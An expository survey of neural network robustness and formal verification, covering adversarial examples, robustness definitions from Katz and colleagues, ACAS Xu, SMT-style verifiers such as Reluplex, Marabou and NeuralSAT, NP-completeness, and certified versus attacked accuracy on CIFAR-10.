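# Measuring the robustness of neural networks, and the cost of verifying it in large ones

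## Robustness, verification and the two open questions

The robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep giving the same answer when its input changes in small or irrelevant ways. An image classifier that recognises a stop sign in a photograph should still recognise it when the camera adds a little noise. Formal verification of a network means proving mathematically that such a property holds for every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite, whereas testing can only check a sample. Researchers began to bring the two subjects together in the mid-2010s, after it was found that accurate networks fail on inputs almost indistinguishable from ones they get right, and as engineers were starting to propose networks for cars and aircraft. Two questions have remained open since: which definition of robustness is worth proving, and how to find a proof for a network of realistic size.

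### Networks, distances and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and its own constant, called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

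ReLUs make a network piecewise linear. Without them, it would be a single linear formula, which is easy to reason about. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the slope depends on which of the two is active. A network with n neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and these combinations account for most of the computation that verification requires.

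A classifier has one output for each label. The value at that output is the network's confidence in the label, and the label with the highest confidence is the network's answer. A network for reading handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and ten outputs.

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how distance is measured. The two most common choices are the L∞ norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel, and the L2 norm, or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, shows the difference with a handwritten 7 whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If every one of the 784 pixels shifts by 0.2, the L∞ distance is 0.2, but the L2 distance is 0.2 × √784, or 5.6. If instead one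 black pixel turns white and the rest stay the same, both distances are 1. The first image is therefore closer to the original under L∞, but the second is closer under L2.

A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input, and its contents depend heavily on the norm. The L∞ ball of radius 1 around the 7 contains every possible image, including all-black and all-white ones. The L2 ball of the same radius allows large changes to only a few pixels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both norms and a count of altered pixels, and concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly.

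Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that the network gets it wrong. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and every sample they tried. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Networks can evidently tolerate random noise much better, since a classifier still got 51% of the digits right when noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

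*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. If every input to a weighted sum is shifted by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε, but its effect grows with n, and images have many pixels. The paper's attack therefore moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the attack made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The picture has become the standard illustration, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

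### Attacks and verifiers

An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Any example it finds proves that the network can fail, but a failed search shows very little, because a stronger attack might still find one. Defensive distillation, a training method proposed as a defense, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks, which succeeded against it on every image they tried. The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. An attack can give only an upper bound on that radius, and a lower bound requires a proof.

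A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification, which formally states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the outputs. It tries to prove that no allowed input breaks the requirement on the outputs. An allowed input that does is a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property in the class it handles. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness more strictly, also requiring that the verifier's counterexamples be genuine.

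Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. Albarghouthi describes one that computes only a guaranteed range for each output over the whole perturbation ball. If the ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 for the first label and 0.3 to 0.4 for the second, every input in the ball gets the second label, which completes the proof. If they are 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.15 to 0.4, they overlap and the result is inconclusive. Some input in the ball may flip the label, or the ranges may be too loose. Someone who treats every such case as a failure will get false alarms but will not miss a violation. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) associates this tradeoff with soundness alone.

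### ACAS Xu, the test case

The early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The system chooses an advisory based on seven inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a left or right turn at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

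The original design used a table of precomputed scores for every advisory instead of a neural network, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Even after thinning, the table covered 120 million discrete states and took over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, where under 120 megabytes would have been acceptable. A network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to produce an advisory. Forty-five small networks then replaced it, one for each combination of vertical-separation time and previous advisory, so that only one small network has to run at a time.

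Each of the 45 networks takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and returns five scores, one for each advisory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) later verified a version in which each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

The single large network imitated the table closely, but its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of the discrete states. It still did slightly better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with near mid-air collisions in 1.27 of every 10,000 encounters against 1.55. Julian and colleagues cautioned that no number of simulations can guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and they pointed to formal proof as a way to get further towards that guarantee.

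A proof needs a specification, and for a system like this an expert can write some by hand. One says that if an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500. Writing such rules takes knowledge of aviation, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification. Robustness is attractive partly because it can be specified for any network without such expertise.

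### What Katz and colleagues proposed to prove

The two open questions appear side by side in a short paper by the team that had just built Reluplex, a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the definition of local robustness that was already common. Write N(x) for the label that a network N gives to an input x. Their Definition 1 calls N δ-locally-robust at a point x₀ if and only if

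∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

A network is locally robust at x₀ if every input within a distance δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. (The radius is δ here because the paper uses ε for something else.) The definition doesn't require that label to be correct, so a network that gave every input the same label would be robust at every point. Local robustness is therefore useful only in a network that is also accurate.

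Katz and colleagues saw two drawbacks to checking robustness one point at a time. First, each proof concerns one point in an infinite space and need not carry over to points that nobody checked. Drawing the points at random from a distribution that resembles the real inputs helps, but only partly. Second, someone has to decide how large a δ to require at each point. A point deep inside the region of one label should have a wide margin around it, while a tiny δ may be acceptable for a point near the boundary between two labels. A verifier can use binary search to find the largest δ that holds at a given point, but it cannot determine whether that δ is large enough. When Katz and colleagues tried five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network, the largest δ at one of them was between 0.025 and 0.05, while at another the network was still robust at 0.1.

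Tuning alone cannot remove the boundary problem. As an intruder gets closer, the right advice has to change at some point from "clear of conflict" to a turn. Any input closer than δ to that change fails Definition 1, even if the network has put the change in exactly the right place.

The same researchers had earlier proposed a global condition on all pairs of nearby inputs in a region, which deals with both drawbacks, but Reluplex could prove it only for networks of a few dozen neurons. They therefore suggested a compromise for the time being. Let C(N, x, ℓ) be the network's confidence that x has label ℓ, and let L be the set of labels. Under their Definition 3, N is (δ, ε)-locally-robust at x₀ if and only if

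∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ ∀ℓ ∈ L: |C(N, x, ℓ) − C(N, x₀, ℓ)| < ε

Definition 3 therefore requires every label's confidence to change by less than ε within the ball. This can be either weaker or stricter than Definition 1. If two labels have confidences of 0.51 and 0.49 at a point near a boundary, and a small step swaps the two values, the label changes and Definition 1 fails. Each confidence has moved by only 0.02, so Definition 3 still holds with ε = 0.05. But if a step lowers the leading confidence from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the label, Definition 3 fails while Definition 1 still holds.

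If the leading label is at least 2ε ahead at x₀, Definition 3 also guarantees what the other definition requires, that the label stays the same, because the leading label can lose less than ε and any other label can gain less than ε. Closer to a boundary there is no such guarantee. Katz and colleagues considered Definition 3 superior because it applies sensibly to any point. However, it allows some changes of label, which matters when an aircraft acts on the label.

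The definition also requires choosing a second number, ε. With δ fixed at 0.018, one of the ACAS Xu networks was robust at three of five arbitrarily chosen points for ε = 0.01, at four for ε = 0.02 and at all five for ε = 0.03. Only ε changed between these results, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one value of it over another.

The paper leaves open how to choose the finite set of points to test, and which δ and ε to use. The researchers hoped for automatic methods that would account for how the training inputs are distributed. The other open problem was scale, since Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but many networks in real use were far larger. The researchers expected running many queries in parallel to help a lot, because each point can be checked separately. The two problems are hard to solve separately, since a definition that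 covers more of the input space also tends to give the solver more work.

Both questions remain open. Albarghouthi's textbook, four years later, includes them in its closing list of challenges, and by then the largest networks had billions of parameters. *MUC-G4* (2025), on verifying compressed networks, still uses the 45 ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark. Developers of verifiers have competed in a yearly contest since 2020, and the report on its latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still compares verifiers on scalability and speed.

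### Four views on what to measure

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus on how to define robustness to attack, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) covers a wide range of measures. Most of the disagreement is among four views. Some researchers study the worst case around data points, taking inputs from a test set and trying to prove that no change within a distance ε of each one alters its label. Others want a guarantee for all pairs of nearby inputs across a whole region, because a deployed system will receive inputs that nobody chose in advance. A third group would rather bound the probability that a random perturbation changes the answer, which distinguishes a network that fails almost everywhere in a ball around an input from one that fails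 only in a tiny part of it. Still others think that norm balls contain the wrong changes, and would take the perturbations from the application, such as a shift in brightness or a partly covered lens.

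## How SMT-style solvers work and why they slow down

To prove local robustness, a solver checks whether any input in the perturbation ball gets a different label. It expresses this question as a formula and searches for values that satisfy it, which would be a counterexample. If it can show that no such values exist, the network is robust at that point.

A SAT solver decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain statements from another theory, such as linear inequalities between real numbers. Reluplex and its successors adapt SMT solving to verify ReLU networks.

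### From a robustness claim to a formula

Most of a network goes into the formula unchanged, because the weighted sums in each layer are already linear equations. An L∞ ball becomes a lower and an upper bound on each input. If a pixel has the value 0.4 and may change by 0.1, its bounds are 0.3 and 0.5. Katz and colleagues point out that linear constraints and ReLUs can also express the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. An L2 ball is round, so no finite set of linear constraints describes it exactly.

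The solver tests the negation of the property. The negation of "every input in the ball keeps the original label" is "some input in the ball gets label A, or label B, or label C", with one option for each of the other labels. Definition 3 limits changes in confidence, so its negation has one option for every label, in which that label's confidence changes by ε or more. The solver can check the options one at a time.

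That leaves the ReLUs. Each neuron gets two variables, z for its weighted sum and r for its result, and r = max(0, z) means the same as

(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z ≤ 0 and r = 0)

A neuron is linear in each of its two states, active and inactive, and the difficulty comes from not knowing which one it is in. Once the solver assumes a state for every neuron, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly. But n neurons give up to 2ⁿ linear programs, and a proof has to rule out every one. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so an exact solver is useful only if it can rule out nearly all of these programs without solving them individually.

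### A small example in full

Let x range over [−1, 1], and let a network compute a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and the output y = 1.5 − a − b. The task is to prove that y is always positive. With the property negated, the formula is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = 1.5 − a − b, y ≤ 0

The method that requires the least computation is bound propagation with plain intervals. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], a and b both lie in [0, 1]. The output is smallest when both are 1 and largest when both are 0, so y lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes negative numbers. But no input produces −0.5, since a = 1 only at x = 1 and b = 1 only at x = −1. The bound is too loose because interval propagation treats a and b as independent, even though both depend on x.

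Both neurons are unstable, meaning that their bounds allow either state, so the solver makes a case split on the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0. The output is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x. The output is 1.5 + x, which is again at least 0.5.

The two cases cover every input and neither allows y ≤ 0, so the property holds. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but one split was enough because the sign of x determines the state of both. Exact solvers rely on a single split often determining the states of more than one neuron.

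Tighter bounds would have made even that split unnecessary. When a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU stays on or below the straight line joining its end points, so its output r satisfies r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels the x and gives a + b ≤ 1, so y ≥ 0.5. Replacing the exact ReLU with linear bounds like these is called a relaxation. It takes more computation than plain intervals, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many splits it avoids.

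### Reluplex: repair first, split last

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may temporarily be out of bounds. At each step, the method picks an out-of-bounds variable and brings it back by adjusting another variable in the same equation, which may push a third variable out of bounds. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can be adjusted to bring it back. In the second case, the linear program has no solution.

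Katz and colleagues added a second kind of temporary error. Reluplex also lets a neuron's result be inconsistent with its weighted sum. It first solves the linear part, ignoring the ReLUs, and then repairs the neurons whose results are wrong. Their example uses the same neurons a and b as above, but with a + b as the output. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

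1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is below its lower bound, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output has to equal a + b, so a rises to 0.5.
3. All the bounds now hold, but a is 0.5 while its weighted sum is still 0. Reluplex repairs the neuron by raising the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum has to equal x, so x rises to 0.5 as well.
5. The weighted sum of b has to equal −x, so it falls to −0.5. The ReLU of −0.5 is 0, which is already the value of b, and everything fits.

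Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting. Some neurons, however, need repair again each time another variable changes, so repairs alone might never end. The implementation therefore splits on a neuron after five attempted repairs, a limit chosen by experiment.

Bound tightening reduces the number of splits. The solver can use any equation in the simplex tableau to derive new bounds on one variable from the bounds on the others. If these show that a neuron's sum cannot be negative, the neuron is active for every input still under consideration, and the solver can drop its "or". Each neuron settled can help to settle others. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening had settled all the rest. Tightening also reveals contradictions, where a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. If the solver is eight splits deep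 and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

To see how much this helped, the researchers ran eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two general-purpose SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of them, and two others solved two queries each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five, which needed splits. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

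All eight queries had solutions, though, and a search can stop at the first solution it finds. Proofs took far longer. One of the specifications concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about four and a half days (394,517 seconds) and timed out on the other four. The proofs took a lot of linear programming, with 1.5 million splits in total, but the average of about 37,000 per network is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

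### Boolean search with a theory check

Reluplex handles most of its splitting inside its arithmetic solver. In the usual design for an SMT solver, called DPLL(T) after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, with T for theory, a SAT engine searches over true-or-false variables and a separate theory solver checks whether each partial choice can satisfy the arithmetic constraints. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) applies this design in a verifier named NeuralSAT. It has one Boolean variable for each neuron, true for active and false for inactive, and its theory solver combines linear programming with bound propagation.

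Their worked example has two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and two hidden neurons:

c = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = d − c − 1

The aim is to prove that y is never positive. Before any decision, the bounds show only that y ≤ 1, since d can reach 2 and c might be 0. NeuralSAT tries making d inactive. Then y = −c − 1, which is at most −1, so this branch cannot contain a violation. NeuralSAT therefore records the conflict clause "d is active", which must hold in the rest of the search.

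With d active, x₁ + x₂ must be more than 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be positive, and the sum inside c is then more than 0.5. So c is active too, which the solver deduces without guessing. Both ReLUs are now linear and the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5. This is another conflict, and since there is no decision left to undo, the proof is complete.

Conflict clauses are more useful in a larger search. Suppose the theory check finds that neuron 3 cannot be active while neuron 17 is inactive. Whenever the solver later sets neuron 3 to active, it can set neuron 17 to active without any arithmetic. A clause that mentions k of n neurons excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of states. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the clauses mentioned 16 neurons on average, so each excluded about 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. The actual saving is smaller,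 because most combinations cannot occur for any input and a solver with good bounds would never have visited them.

Stored clauses also make restarting worthwhile. If the search has gone on too long, NeuralSAT drops all its decisions, keeps the clauses and tries the neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 hard robustness problems for image classifiers. NeuralSAT solved 58 of them with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment shows the benefit of restarting with stored clauses but not the separate benefit of learning them. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, solved all 60 problems without clause learning.

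Clause learning seems to help most when the property is true. *DeepCDCL* (2024) describes another clause-learning verifier and reports that it was faster than Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in most cases on ACAS Xu and handwritten digits, especially for queries with no counterexample. This is expected, because a proof has to deal with every branch, so each branch that a clause removes saves work.

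Most network verifiers still don't work this way. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that these verifiers either mix the Boolean and arithmetic parts completely or separate them so much that little information passes between them. The paper's verifier, also called PICID, puts Marabou underneath CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, and focuses on keeping conflict clauses short. The simplest conflict clause lists every split that led to a dead end, including irrelevant ones. PICID analyzes the proof of the dead end to identify which splits mattered.

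In the earlier example, the case x ≥ 0 is contradictory because the equations give x + y = 1.5, but the bounds x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0 limit x + y to at most 1. If the solver had also split on an unrelated neuron, the contradiction would not depend on that split. The clause could therefore leave it out, and a shorter clause excludes more combinations.

### What Marabou adds

Marabou is a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex by the same team, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it has changed since. It now uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of repairing neurons one by one. DeepSoI adds up how far all the neurons are from obeying their ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, at which point it has a solution. If that fails, Marabou splits on the neuron it estimates has the most influence on the total.

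Marabou speeds up each split by giving every ReLU an extra variable, s = r − z, which is never negative. The neuron is active when s is 0 and inactive when r is 0. The solver can therefore assume either state by lowering an upper bound to zero, which avoids adding an equation and recomputing the whole simplex tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the running time of the simplex part. Marabou also propagates bounds through the entire network at every step of the search, whereas Reluplex tightened them one equation at a time. It can divide a query among several processors, and it supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear function as well as linear layers.

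The newest addition tightens the relaxation. The straight-line bound from the small example looks at one neuron at a time, so a relaxed network may allow many neurons to be at their worst together when no real input does that. An inequality that covers several neurons jointly can exclude some of these impossible combinations, but joint inequalities take a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses a scheme in which a group of d neurons needs 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 inequalities, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method therefore computes them for only two or three neurons in one layer, and only before the first split. It chooses the neurons by adapting a rule that other verifiers use to decide where to split.

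Shmuel and Katz tried this on 344 local robustness queries about networks that classify handwritten digits, with a limit of just under four hours per query. Marabou solved 301 with the partial method, 202 with its ordinary bounds, and 94 with joint inequalities for nearly all neurons. Solved queries took 619 seconds on average with the partial method and 751 with ordinary bounds.

The gain depends heavily on the network. Of the 99 additional queries, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On most of the networks, ordinary Marabou solved dozens of easy queries faster, because those queries didn't need the better bounds, which take time to compute. On one network with more complicated activation functions, the most computationally intensive method did best, solving all 36 queries, while the partial method solved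 29.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

None of these improvements removes the exponential worst case, and probably nothing will. The reason comes from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists believe such a method exists.

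Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the yearly verification competition uses a compact version of this idea, which Ladner and colleagues describe. Each Boolean variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the network has a single hidden layer.

Take the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". It fails only when x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true. One ReLU can detect this:

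max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The result is 1 for the failing assignment and 0 for the other seven. With one such neuron for each clause, the network can compute its first output, y₁, as 1 minus the sum of the neurons' results, so y₁ equals 1 only if every clause holds.

Inputs don't have to be 0 or 1, so y₁ can be 1 even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, every clause neuron returns 0, and y₁ is 1. A second output, y₂, forces the inputs to be binary, using two more ReLUs for each variable. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. If y₂ is the sum of these terms, requiring y₂ ≤ 0 leaves only inputs made of zeros and ones.

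A 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with c + 2v hidden neurons. Some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that answered every such query quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The benchmark contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. It is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since the organisers know every correct answer in advance.

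A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists can be enormous. Marabou records such a proof as a tree that grows with every split, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons.

The reduction shows that one hidden layer is enough for the worst case, so depth isn't the underlying cause. But it is limited evidence about the networks people train, because it uses a network whose weights encode a logic puzzle and a specification that lets every input range from 0 to 1. In a small ball around a photograph, many neurons may be stable, and if only k are unstable, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations to consider, however large the network is.

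A small number of inputs also helps. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, which would allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of states if every combination were possible. But each neuron changes state along a flat boundary, and 50 flat boundaries can divide the five-dimensional input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, each with one combination. Duong and colleagues also point out that SAT and SMT solvers handle many large problems from real applications, even though SAT itself is NP-complete.

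Trained networks are still not necessarily easy to verify. The tool ReluSplitter, which Ladner and colleagues include among the competition's benchmarks, makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, while leaving the function it computes exactly the same. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, and can't be predicted from the number of neurons alone.

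### Where the time goes

Katz and colleagues' 2017 timings for their five-point test of Definition 3 (δ = 0.018) show the same thing for a single ACAS Xu network. The times below are in seconds, and all but those in the last column are from one machine.

| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.03, five machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (not robust) | 7,548 (not robust) | 38,161 | 9,145 |
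| 2 | 1,272 | 989 | 747 | 191 |
| 3 | 460 | 480 | 400 | 93 |
| 4 | 17 (not robust) | 774 | 512 | 132 |
| 5 | 1,479 | 1,115 | 934 | 230 |

At ε = 0.03 the proof took more than ten hours at the first point and between 400 and 934 seconds at the others. The network, radius and tolerance were the same, so size alone cannot explain a difference of 40 to 95 times. The results for smaller ε suggest that the first point took longer because the property holds there by only a small margin, since it is false for ε = 0.02 and true for ε = 0.03. Rough bounds can rule out a branch that is far from a violation, but when the margin is small the solver probably has to split many times before its bounds are tight enough.

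The radius matters just as much, because it affects how many neurons are unstable. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness at one point for increasing L∞ radii. The proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1, so a tenfold increase in radius made it take more than 2,400 times as long. Global robustness is even harder to verify. The query contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it covers a larger input region, so the solver can settle fewer of them in advance.

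Some neurons count as unstable only because their bounds are loose. This gets worse with depth, because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the layer before. Suppose a neuron adds up 50 values with weights of average absolute value 0.2. If plain intervals give each value a range of width w, the sum gets a range of width 10w. The ReLU cuts off the part below zero, but a few such layers can still make the bounds nearly useless. The solver then splits on neurons whose state is the same for every input in the ball.

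Every branch that the bounds don't rule out must be solved with linear programming. On a large network, Reluplex may need millions of pivots, the basic step of the simplex method, and each one updates a table of coefficients whose size grows with the network's. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers for this because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Faster verifiers now avoid most of the linear programs and rely on bound propagation, which runs well on graphics processors.

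Solvers also repeat a lot of work. Bounds derived after a split are valid only below that split, and without clause learning the solver may find the same conflict many times in different branches. Finding the robustness radius of an input also requires a series of queries about balls with the same centre, and most verifiers start from scratch on each query.

Katz and colleagues suggested sharing results between runs in 2017, but warned that a neuron that keeps one state in one region may not do so in another. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved that every conflict clause from an old query still holds in a new one if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the old one also allowed. A clause from a large ball is therefore valid in a smaller ball inside it, but a clause from the smaller ball may not hold in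 the larger one. Reusing clauses in Marabou made sequences of related queries up to 1.9 times as fast, a useful speedup but a modest one compared with the differences in the table.

Using more machines also helps, up to a point. The five-machine runs in the table gave each machine a different label to check, and the proofs at ε = 0.03 finished about four times as fast. Once each label has its own machine, any further division has to split the search itself. By default, Marabou divides the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs and splits on neurons otherwise. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 smaller problems, but doing the same to the 784 pixels of a digit would give 2⁷⁸⁴. When Marabou splits on neurons, each extra level of splits can double the number of branches, so in the worst case doubling the number of machines allows only one more level in the same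 time.

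## The case for worst-case robustness around data points

Someone trying to fool a classifier searches for a change to the input that works, and one is enough. Researchers who favour worst-case measures therefore count any harmful change within the perturbation ball as a failure, however unlikely it would be to occur by chance.

The worst change can do far more damage than a typical one. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour images in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every input in the most harmful direction. This moves a sum with weights of equal size about 55 times (√3,072) as far as random shifts of the same size typically do, because most of the random shifts cancel out.

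A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still have no defence against an attacker. The RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks image classifiers by how well they resist attacks, includes an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. When an attack can change every colour value by up to 8/255, or eight steps on the scale of an ordinary image file, its accuracy falls to 0%.

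Nobody could test every image in a ball of that size. With 17 possible settings for each colour value, it contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images that an ordinary file can store. A single proof covers all of them and the infinitely many points in between. The proof holds whether a change comes from an attacker or a noisy sensor, so nobody has to estimate how likely each change is.

If the property is false, a complete verifier returns a counterexample, which can help repair the network. In adversarial training, the most common way to make networks more robust, a program repeatedly attacks the training images and adjusts the weights until the network classifies the altered versions correctly too.

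The definition depends only on inputs, labels and a distance, so it applies to every kind of classifier. Researchers can compare networks with different designs on the same images and at the same ε.

### Bounds from attacks and proofs

The quantity they would ideally compare is true robust accuracy. For n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, it is the share of inputs xᵢ for which

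∀x: ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε ⇒ N(x) = yᵢ

Unlike local robustness, this measure requires the label to be correct. A network that labelled every photograph "horse" would therefore score only 10% on CIFAR-10, where 10% of the test photographs show horses.

Computing true robust accuracy requires determining whether the network is robust around each test input, which is rarely possible, so researchers put bounds on it. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network still labels correctly after an attack, is an upper bound because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. This gives a lower bound, since the verifier may have run out of time on other inputs that are also robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the aim as tightening the interval around the true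 value by improving the verification of each input.

Suppose a verifier proves a network robust on 620 of 1,000 photographs, the network misclassifies another 300 either before or after an attack, and the remaining 80 are undecided. True robust accuracy is then between 62% and 70%. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a much narrower interval, from 32.24% certified to 32.64% under attack. Its designers trained it to make proofs easier, and it labels only 44.73% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without an attack.

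The leading networks on the RobustBench leaderboard are much larger, and the leaderboard gives only an upper bound on their robust accuracy. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and adds results from other attacks when those lower the accuracy further. The top network at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It labels 93.68% of the photographs correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly more, 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

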